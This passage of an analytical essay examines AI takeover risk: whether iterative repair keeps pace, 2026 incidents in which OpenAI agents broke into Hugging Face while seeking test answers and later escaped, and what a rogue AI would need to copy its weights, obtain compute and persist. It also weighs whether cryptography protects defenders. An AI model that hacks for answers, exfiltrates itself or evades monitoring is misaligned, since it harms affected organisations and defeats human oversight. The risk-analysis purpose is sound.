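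Christiano disputes that there will be one great leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. He argues that developers will keep training and testing as ability gradually rises, so each fix needs to work only on a slightly stronger system, where they can test it again. They can also create a deceptive model in the laboratory and practise detecting it, rather than wait for deception to appear by itself. He admits that developers will not notice the problems that deception hides unless they solve deception first, but says they can then study those problems too.

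Increasing AI systems' ability in small steps helps only if people can see at each step whether the repair still works. A patient thief would return 20 dollars, then 40, until he was trusted with an amount worth stealing. Christiano's reply is strongest for faults that become visible as ability grows, and depends on laboratory work for those that don't. OpenAI's 2025 statement takes a middle position, describing lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive for future systems".

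*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on Anthropic's research blog, accepts that developers may not know how to align a system at the first attempt. It proposes safeguards that would catch a misaligned model and let developers correct it, much as bumpers over the gutters of a bowling lane keep a beginner's ball heading for the pins. Developers would make testing these safeguards a top priority. This improves on waiting for accidents, because developers would build the ability to correct a system in advance. But the plan is for early human-level systems, and the safeguards have to withstand the model they are meant to catch.

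### How the risk adds up

A simple model shows how much depends on whether repairs keep pace. Suppose each serious failure has a 2% chance of being irrecoverable, and people repair something after every failure they survive. The 2% and the rates of change below are invented.

If each failure has a 2% chance of being irrecoverable and repairs never change that chance, people survive 50 failures with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the total risk is about 64%. If each repair halves the chance instead, the risks are 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, and the total stays below 4% however many failures there are. But if each new system is more capable and the chance grows by a tenth of its value with each failure, the twentieth failure has a 12% chance of being irrecoverable, and the total risk by then is about 70%.

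| Chance that a failure is irrecoverable | Total risk after 10 failures | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| Starts at 2% and halves each time | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Starts at 2% and grows by a tenth each time | 28% | 70% | 100% |

Repairs will probably lower the chance that a failure becomes catastrophic while growing ability raises it, so the net effect matters. If growing ability raises the chance by a tenth between failures and each repair halves it, the total chance of catastrophe still stays below 5%. If the chance falls by only 5% from one failure to the next, the total eventually reaches about 33%, even though a developer could truthfully report improvement after every incident.

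A commenter on *Irretrievability* observed that the chance of the *n*th failure being irrecoverable must shrink faster than 1/*n*, or else an irrecoverable failure becomes certain in the long run. This is correct if the failures are independent, but getting close to certainty can take a very large number of failures. If the chance were 2% divided by *n*, the probability of at least one irrecoverable failure would be about 9% after 50 failures and only 25% after a million.

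LeCun's comparison with aviation assumes that the chance of a mistake wiping out humanity always stays practically zero. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that mistakes "may hurt some people", as cars and aeroplanes have, but "will not wipe out humanity". If so, the number of failures doesn't matter to humanity's survival. According to the same page, he considers today's language models uncontrollable, but too weak to be a threat. Such models have now broken into several companies, which makes it harder to believe that they are too weak.

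Narayanan and Kapoor, like OpenAI, need a weaker assumption, that the chance of disaster falls quickly enough as people learn and society becomes more resilient. Their critics could accept that most repairs work and still expect disaster if that chance rises as AI becomes more capable. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) similarly argues, in response to Narayanan and Kapoor, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

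No row of the table fits Yudkowsky's view that the chance of a failure being irrecoverable is close to zero while systems are weak and then jumps. Suppose the chance is zero for the first 50 failures and 50% for the next. People would reach the 51st failure very confident, having recovered from all the others. Past recoveries are weak evidence about whether such a jump is coming, and they are weaker evidence than one might expect even about a constant risk. If every failure had nearly a 6% chance of being irrecoverable, people would still survive 50 in a row about one time in 20.

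### Would a warning shot help?

Many people who doubt that small repairs will suffice hope that a warning shot will change what governments and companies do. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested pausing at roughly human-level AI, where mistakes would be large enough to teach people something but too small to disempower them permanently. The commenter noted that this would require a worldwide willingness to pause and a correct judgement of where that level is.

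There might be no clear warning. Christiano expects no consensus about catastrophic risk until the risk is already substantial, and warns that there may be no "fire alarm". He also thinks an attempted takeover could be abrupt. But he doubts that AI systems will conceal their abilities until then, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back. He expects that before any AI system can defeat humanity, people will have seen other systems do something slightly less impressive.

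That argument works better for abilities than for aims. A system can do its best at every task it is given and still hide what it would do with more power. Yudkowsky expects that a system that reasons correctly won't attempt a takeover it would lose. If so, the warning shots will come mainly from reckless systems and ones that misjudge their chances. When such incidents stop, people won't know from that alone whether the newer systems are safer or are waiting for a better chance.

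A warning also has to change what people do. In *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, an exchange with LeCun, one participant distinguishes the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat and stop. The second claim is a reason to measure the danger and build institutions that can slow down if it is large. The participant thinks the real disagreement is about how much warning people will get and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop. In 2019, Christiano thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence.

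He sees another reason why companies might not learn the right lesson. Engineers normally have to solve a problem before their product will work, but a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Customers will pay for an agent that does its work well, whatever it would do in situations that haven't arisen yet. So a company can fix every fault that hurts sales without fixing the most dangerous one.

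The Hugging Face attack was a warning shot because it showed that agents could take over much of another company's systems, yet Hugging Face recovered within days. It led OpenAI to pause some of its training and make repairs, and Anthropic to search its own records. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, still had a similar incident within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure.

### What people learned in 2026

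Iterative correction went badly between May and July. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, but the attack still happened in July. The repair just before the attack erased the agents' messages but did not keep the agents off the internet. Wentworth's software executive had a similar problem, since the repair removed a sign of the fault without fixing it.

On July 20, OpenAI published its account of the long-running model and wrote that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The same day, it learned that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The successful repair concerned a model that employees were using under close monitoring, while the attack came from agents in training and testing, where the company was not running the monitors that read models' reasoning. The attack therefore does not directly contradict OpenAI's conclusion, but it shows that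 a lesson learned in one part of a company may not protect another.

The attack also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a system will have to earn trust before it can do serious harm. These agents did their damage before release, during the stage when developers are supposed to find out whether a model is safe. Nobody had adopted the agents or given them an important job.

Later in the year, correction worked better. OpenAI's staff recognised the September escape within minutes and ended it within hours, whereas the earlier problem had gone on for weeks. In Anthropic's recreation of one of its incidents, newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. Both companies had found causes, including training that rewarded cheating and networks left open, and begun to remove them.

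A commenter on *Irretrievability* argued that the danger depends heavily on whether failed alignment produces systems that scheme for power or systems that only cheat and make mistakes. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test. They had no reason to hold on to Hugging Face's servers after that search, so they were much easier to remove than an intruder trying to stay. People can learn a lot from such failures about sandboxes, alerts and the habits that training creates, but much less about how to remove a system that resists.

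A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee fewer catastrophes either, because their number also depends on how many copies developers run and what share of failures people cannot undo. If a new model crosses boundaries a tenth as often but developers run ten times as many copies, there will be as many failures as before. If the new model is also better at breaking into computers, a larger share of those failures may be impossible to undo. In 2026 the companies measured how often their models crossed a boundary, but the calculation above depends heavily on the 2% of failures that people could not undo. That share depends on what an AI system can do once it is inside a network.

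## What would an AI need in order to take over networks, and how close are today's systems?

To take over networks and keep them, an AI system would need a model to run, hardware to run it on, money or stolen accounts to pay for the hardware, a way into other organisations' systems, and a way to survive attempts to remove it. A system without hardware of its own depends on its developer. As far as anyone has reported, the model behind the Hugging Face break-in ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could switch it off.

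Today's best models can break into a small, fairly well-protected network without human help. There is much less evidence that they could keep themselves running afterwards, and the hardware a large model needs is probably still the biggest obstacle.

### A terabyte of weights

An agent could download an open-weight model with little difficulty, as anyone can. It could then give the model instructions and leave it running, though the model would not be a copy of the agent.

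An agent would find it harder to copy its own weights, the numbers its model learned in training, partly because of their size. One trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit per second could send them out in about 2.2 hours. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy takes 100 days, which gives staff far more time to notice it.

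| Size of the weights | Copying time at 1 gigabit per second | Copying time with a cap of 10 gigabytes a day | 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 10 days | 2 |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 100 days | 13 |
| 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 500 days | 63 |

A cap this low might suit a group of research computers, but not a popular chatbot as a whole. At about six bytes per English word, 10 gigabytes is roughly 1.7 billion words. A service that sent 1,700 words a day to each of a billion people would need a thousand times as much, and the weights would equal only a tenth of one day's traffic. The developer could cap each server separately, but would also have to watch the total.

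RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights and considers the weights' large size an advantage for the defender (RAND, 2024). The model's architecture, the plan of how its calculations fit together, is so much smaller that an engineer could memorise it. RAND also points out that most work with a model doesn't require free access to the full weights, so developers can offer access through interfaces that resist copying. An agent doesn't need to read its own weights to do its job either. But at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

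### How well developers guard the weights

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and Level 2 is meant to stop professionals who look for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

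RAND designed these levels to protect against human thieves. An AI system that tried to copy its own weights would be more like a dishonest employee, since it already runs inside the company. Level 3 therefore seems to be the minimum that a developer worried about escape should accept, and even Level 3 would be too weak against a system as good at hacking as a state agency.

Developers are not close to Security Level 5, the top level. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, a project at the Institute for Security and Technology, the best current practice falls short of Level 5 and will probably still fall short when AI begins to automate AI research. The project wants American laboratories to be able to reach Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. It has working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and staff, because a thief needs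 a weakness in only one of them.

Much of the equipment needed to secure the most advanced AI systems doesn't exist yet. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of these systems and defend them against a determined attack by a highly capable state. Building full-scale facilities that can do both would cost tens of billions of dollars. A leading laboratory's software can contain billions of lines of code, which makes it very hard to secure. AI chips would also need better protection against tampering, and the American government hasn't shared some of its technology for this.

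Nevo, who led RAND's study, doubts that companies will fix this by themselves. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

### Somewhere to run, and a way to pay

Copied weights do nothing until someone runs them. For a model to work at a useful speed, its weights normally have to fit in the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, plus room for the model's working data. Servers usually contain eight such chips, so the model would need two servers, which together can draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as about 16 average American homes.

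Ordinary malicious software may take up a few megabytes or less and can hide on almost any laptop. A one-terabyte AI model would fill the memory of more than 60 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Engineers can split a model across many machines, but it would run very slowly if those machines had to exchange their results over home internet connections. A large model therefore has to run mainly in data centres. There are far fewer data centres than computers, and their owners pay for the electricity and can see which chips are busy.

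This advantage may not last. A model of 100 gigabytes needs only two of the same chips, which would be much easier to overlook, and developers keep finding ways to make smaller models more capable. A large model running elsewhere could also control small programs on many laptops, though people would then have a single place to switch off.

The system would also have to pay for computing. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost $768 a day, or about $280,000 a year. Companies that rent out computers can refuse customers who fail identity checks and cut off those who stop paying. A stolen account avoids the identity check, but its real owner gets the bill. Human criminals already earn money online and use stolen accounts, so these obstacles wouldn't reliably stop an AI, but they give several companies a chance to notice it.

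### Tests of replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for the skills they would need to copy themselves. Its RepliBench tests include passing identity checks for financial services and buying cloud computing time. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 tests, with ten attempts at each. These tests fall into four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it, and staying there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

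The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. AISI used simplified tasks and thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. AISI also had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate without being prompted to.

An AI system with a 60% success rate on separate tasks would have a lower chance of escaping, because it would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing. If escape took four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success, an attempt would succeed about 13% of the time. Twenty independent attempts, however, would give about a 94% chance of at least one success, so the risk depends heavily on whether people notice the failures and stop further attempts.

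These results are also more than a year old. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, and the 60% figure is probably too low for the best ones. Nobody can say by how much without repeating the tests.

### Breaking into other networks

Much newer results on break-ins come from AISI, which tests models on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. In AISI's 2025 tests on a nine-stage range, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the other two.

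Six months later, a model could finish a whole simulated attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower", a simulation no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But both networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them.

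AISI also measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure their limits. But only six of those tasks were eight hours or longer, and AISI didn't know whether the jump was the start of a new trend.

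AISI then built harder ranges. On December 1, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports tests on a simulated research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took control in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its success in all 12 suggests that its true success rate on this range is above about 78%.

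The five hours in that headline presumably describe a fast run, because *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With no guidance beyond a goal, the models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Several things made the test easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody was watching, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. A network configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models ran without their usual safeguards, as did those in some of the break-ins earlier in the year.

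In other ways a real company might be easier to attack. The simulated one had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that most organisations accumulate. It also ran everything on its own premises, while most companies rely on cloud services, which may be easier or harder to attack than the result suggests.

The test still shows that good security settings alone will not keep the best models out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design of Zero Energy, warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress changes the risks for every organisation. These abilities may also spread quickly. AISI's 2025 report put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds for hacking, anyone could have a model able to solve Zero Energy by about mid-2027.

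### Staying in place

Breaking into a network is only useful to a rogue AI if it can stay there. Staff can cancel passwords, wipe machines and restore backups, and the AI has to survive all of this while paying for its hardware or stealing it. Staying in place was among the weakest skills in AISI's replication tests, and the cyber ranges hardly measure it, because a run of Zero Energy ended when the model reached its goal.

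The best evidence comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies shared the models' raw reasoning and private information about how they monitored the models. METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures.

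METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. Its assessment is also less independent than an official inspection would be. Companies could withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, and METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. However, the companies could not veto the published report.

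The quick removal of OpenAI's agents from Hugging Face fits METR's judgement, but it is weak evidence because those agents had little reason to stay. Nobody has published a test in which a current model tries to stay in a large network while a competent team tries to remove it. People would learn more about the danger of takeover from such a test than from another cyber range that ends when the model gets in.

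### Could one escaped system grow into a threat?

In a scenario exercise in Washington, a group that included AI researchers and former officials faced an AI that had openly gone rogue. The players shut down AI around the world and unplugged the servers, but finishing took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players considered the game lost. They largely agreed that the system would probably find a way to expand its power, perhaps by deceiving people or breaking into more machines.

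The players decided this outcome themselves, so the exercise is evidence of what informed people fear and cannot show what a real system would do. But they made an instructive mistake when they shut down every AI they could find, because they lost the systems that might have helped them find and fight the one that remained.

The main reply to this fear is that defenders would have far more hardware, and AI systems about as capable, since a developer whose model escapes still has the original. Suppose the escaped copy runs on 16 chips while the defenders have ten million. If it doubled its hardware every month, it would need about 13 months to reach 100,000 chips, or 1% of the defenders' total. By then, at the rate of power use given earlier, it would draw about 125 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. If defenders removed half of its hardware each month, it would not grow.

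Paul Christiano calls a general form of this reply the "strategy-stealing assumption". If people solve alignment, aligned AI systems can use whatever strategies a rogue system could, so the side with more resources should keep its lead. This is a strong argument against panic over one stolen copy of a model like today's, because the copy would have little hardware and could not easily train a better successor.

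Having more chips would protect defenders less against a superintelligence. They need AI systems they can trust, and if the escaped system is a copy of their best model, whatever made it go rogue may also be present in the copies they are counting on. They could use an older model that they trust more, but it would be less capable. A rogue system could also threaten to harm people, which its opponents would be unwilling to do. And it might not need to own much hardware if it could persuade people who did.

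Even where the reply holds, defenders have to use their advantage. Having ten million more chips helps little if those chips are busy answering customers' questions and no one has authority to reassign them. People might also have to let their own AI systems act faster than anyone could supervise, which would mean giving up some of the control they were trying to defend. It is also unclear when they could stop, because they could not be sure they had found every copy of the weights. A copy on an unplugged drive uses no power and sends no traffic.

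## Do the limits of physics and mathematics protect the defender?

The limits of physics and mathematics protect some things very well. If people use a one-time pad correctly, no amount of intelligence or computing power will recover the message from its encrypted form. Most encryption has no such guarantee, though, and an intruder who controls the computer where someone reads the message doesn't need to break the encryption. These limits can therefore help people keep a superintelligence from taking over a network, but only where engineers have built defenses that rely on them and attackers cannot bypass those defenses.

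### Treating superintelligence as an attacker

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise their 2025 RAND report, where they hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. They argue that computation, information theory and the physical world would still limit a superintelligence, and that engineers could use those limits to delay it, expose it and sometimes stop it. They don't claim that any defence would be perfect.

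They divide the problem into four parts, as security engineers do for ordinary attackers. Primitives are the basic building blocks, which depend on mathematics or physics. Protocols are the rules for combining them. Practices are the real-world constraints that keep protocols usable. The threat model describes exactly what the attacker can do.

Suppose a hospital sends its records to a backup site every night. The primitive is a cipher, a method for scrambling data with a secret key. The protocol determines how the two sites agree on a key and confirm each other's identity. The practices include how often staff change the key and who may hold it. The threat model might assume an attacker who can record everything on the line but cannot enter either building. If the attacker can enter a building, the hospital will still lose its records even if the cipher works perfectly, so calling the system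 "secure" means little without specifying what the attacker can do.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with a story about two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. (This is a different Alice from the one who builds devices for a boxed AI.) Vermeer and Heitzenrater make AIvan more capable at each stage and ask how Alice and Bob could respond.

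At first AIvan can find keys stored on a connected computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. They then add Faraday shielding, a conductive enclosure that blocks radio waves, because electronic equipment can give off faint signals. Next they adopt post-quantum algorithms, ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. By the end AIvan may have invented new physics, and Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad made from true randomness.

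Each step forces AIvan to use more time, computing power or energy, and gives people more chances to notice it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call this "deliberate cost imposition". The steps also inconvenience the defenders. An offline key is more trouble to use than a stored one, and a one-time pad is so much trouble that hardly anyone uses it. The story is also about a single message between two people who know they have an enemy, which is much easier to protect than a hospital.

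### Why nobody can break a one-time pad

A computer stores a message as a string of bits, each 0 or 1. To use a one-time pad, Alice and Bob need a secret key of random bits that is as long as the message. Alice compares the message with the key bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, she sends 1101. Bob compares 1101 with the key in the same way and recovers 1011.

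AIvan intercepts 1101 and tries every key. The key 0110 gives the message 1011, the key 1101 gives 0000, and each of the sixteen possible messages comes from exactly one key. Since all the keys were equally likely, AIvan has learned nothing about which message Alice sent. More computing power wouldn't help, because AIvan would still end up with the same sixteen messages.

The mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. Let M be the message, C the encrypted version and *n* the number of bits. Whatever the message, exactly one of the 2ⁿ equally likely keys turns it into C, so P(C|M) = 2⁻ⁿ for every message, and P(C) = 2⁻ⁿ too. Bayes' rule then gives:

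P(M|C) = P(C|M) × P(M) / P(C) = P(M).

If, before intercepting anything, AIvan thought there was a 90% chance that Alice would write "yes", it should still think so afterwards. The proof doesn't depend on AIvan's abilities, so it applies to any attacker.

But the key must be random, secret and used only once. If Alice uses a key for two messages, AIvan can compare the encrypted versions to cancel out the key and see exactly where the messages differ, which is often enough to work out both. A pad also hides only the content. AIvan can still see that Alice sent something and roughly how long it was, and could alter it on the way. Other codes can detect alterations with a similar mathematical guarantee, though they use up more of the key.

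The greatest difficulty with one-time pads is delivering the keys. A one-terabyte drive holds enough random bits to encrypt about 170 billion words, so two control rooms could exchange written orders for decades after a single delivery by courier. But a connection carrying one gigabit per second would use up almost eleven such drives a day. One-time pads could protect a few vital messages, such as an order to disconnect a power station, but not ordinary internet traffic.

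A pad also doesn't protect the computers at either end. If AIvan controls Alice's laptop, it can read the message before she encrypts it. And a server normally accepts valid login details no matter who presents them, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

### The cost of trying every key

For convenience, most ciphers use a short key to protect a large amount of data. As a result, only one key will normally decrypt the data into something sensible, so an attacker who tries every key will recognise the right one. The defence is to have too many keys to try. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3 × 10^38.

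The laws of physics set a minimum on the energy an ordinary computer needs to try them all. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An ordinary computer erases at least one bit whenever it replaces one key with the next, so the minimum energy for the whole search is this figure multiplied by the number of keys.

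| Key length | Minimum energy to count through all keys | Comparison | Steps for a quantum search | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10^18 joules | About three days of the world's electricity | 2^64 | Nearly 600 years |
| 256 bits | 3 × 10^56 joules | The Sun's output for about 3 × 10^22 years | 2^128 | About 10^22 years |

The minimum energy needed to try every 128-bit key is surprisingly low. These keys are safe from today's computers mainly because real machines use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. The best Bitcoin mining chips, which also work by making enormous numbers of guesses, use about five billion times the minimum per guess. At that rate, trying 2^128 keys would take tens of millions of years of the world's electricity. A superintelligence might design much better chips, so defenders who want to rely on physical limits should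 use 256-bit keys. Running the computer at the temperature of deep space would lower the minimum about a hundredfold, which would make no practical difference to the security of the longer key.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, keeping enough of a record to run every step backwards, and so avoid most of the erasing. No known law sets a minimum energy for each reversible step, although such machines generally have to run slowly to save energy. The figure of 3 × 10^56 joules is therefore a limit only on ordinary computers. But a reversible computer would still have to go through the keys, and at 10^30 keys per second, it would need about 4 × 10^39 years to try all 2^256.

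Quantum computers weaken the limit in another way. Their basic steps are reversible, although correcting their errors erases information. They can also run a search method, discovered by Lov Grover in 1996, that finds a key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps. That reduces 2^128 steps to 2^64, which a very advanced attacker might manage, since a million quantum computers working together could cut the 600 years in the table to about seven months. But it reduces 2^256 steps only to 2^128. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better if the attacker can find the key only by guessing and checking.

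The last condition matters most, because these limits apply to an attacker who searches blindly, and people usually break ciphers by finding a shortcut. AI systems have begun to find shortcuts too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using its Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The model took about 60 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. For the largest version it fell from 2^288 to 2^182. That is still impractical, but nobody could have learned of the shortcut by calculating the energy a blind search needs.

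### Secrets that depend on hard problems

A one-time pad is secure because the intercepted message doesn't contain the information AIvan wants. With nearly all other encryption, the message does contain it, and AIvan has to solve a mathematical problem to extract it. RSA, for example, which websites have used for decades, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but it is believed to be, because many clever people have looked for a method that would be fast on ordinary computers and haven't found one.

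| Method | What an attacker would need | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | The key, or a mistake in how people use it | Proved secure |
| AES with a 256-bit key | A shortcut that nobody has found | Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version only |
| RSA | A large quantum computer, or a new method for ordinary ones | The US government plans to phase it out |
| ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard | A far better attack on lattice problems | The US standards agency remains confident in it |

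The security of these methods depends partly on whether P equals NP. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, and P contains those for which it can also quickly find one. Checking a key is quick, so if P equalled NP and the method for finding answers were fast in practice, an attacker could find the keys to every cipher of this kind. A one-time pad would still be secure, because AIvan has no way to check a guess. A proof that P and NP differ would show that some cases of some problems are hard, but a particular cipher might still be easy to break.

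The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes P and NP differ, but expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He has good reason to expect none, since a proof would have to rule out every efficient method, including ones nobody has imagined. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he admits that a few years ago he didn't foresee AI models finding mathematical proofs for themselves, and he has since given up predicting what they will prove next.

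### What the hardness results of 2026 changed

In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had used since 1999 to argue that other problems were hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition involves up to three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so the exponent always grows at least in proportion to *n*.

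The new method reduces the exponent to roughly *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The fraction multiplying *n* approaches zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring a constant factor, it is about 0.97 for a million variables. It is still 0.5 for 2^256 variables, a number not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

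The constants make the method even less practical. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own choices, that the method just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions), which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow also predicts that no version of the method will beat the programs people already use to solve these puzzles.

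Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a hypothesis from 1990 can replace the newer one in many results, with very slightly weaker numbers. The older hypothesis rules out methods that take only about 2^(n^0.99) steps, or 2 raised to any other fixed power of *n* below 1. The new method doesn't contradict it.

So the refutation did not itself break any encryption, but it matters more as evidence about how far to trust beliefs of this kind. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) records that several well-known hardness conjectures fell within a few weeks. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers takes about *n*² steps. The new method takes *n*^1.9992, which would save about 1% for a list of a million numbers if everything else were equal. The paper concludes that researchers need lower bounds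 that don't depend on any unproved hypothesis. Defenders need them too, but nobody knows how to prove such a bound for most encryption.

### The lattice attack

Then, on November 30, Anthropic published results directly relevant to encryption people use. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given place, seem to be very hard. A large quantum computer could break RSA, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based its main post-quantum standards on lattice problems. Lattice encryption already protects many web connections and the messaging services Signal and iMessage.

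Anthropic's internal model found a quantum method for certain lattices with extra structure, which the standards use for efficiency. The method's running time is about *n*^(log *n*), where *n* measures the size of each structured component. Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the work from 2^64 to 2^81, while with an exponential method the work might rise from 2^256 to 2^512. So making these components larger adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

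However, the constants matter. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. The speed-up also comes from increasing *n*, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried mistake is a bigger risk.

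Anthropic's other results were reassuring. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of the company's four papers support the security of lattice systems. Anthropic also found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and none with quantum computers on lattices without the extra structure. An AI system's failure to break something is useful evidence, especially if people know how much effort went into the attempt, and the cryptographers' group has asked AI developers to share this information.

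But another result shows how quickly this research is advancing. In *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, Gao, Han and Hu (2026) worked with OpenAI's models to find faster ways for ordinary computers to attack problem families associated with all seven lattice candidates in the third round of NIST's selection. The new methods are faster only when the problems are large enough, and they do not reduce the known security of the sizes people use. The cryptographers' group expects Anthropic's quantum attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether any improvement will extend to the standards.

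On December 3, NIST (2026) responded that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards. The two positions are consistent because a large quantum computer would break RSA with far less effort than the new attack needs against the standards. A day earlier, American cyber agencies had said that discoveries by AI companies affect some cryptography in use, though they saw no immediate, widespread threat (reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026)). Anthropic's published lattice attack is far too slow to affect any real system, so the agencies were presumably warning about something else.

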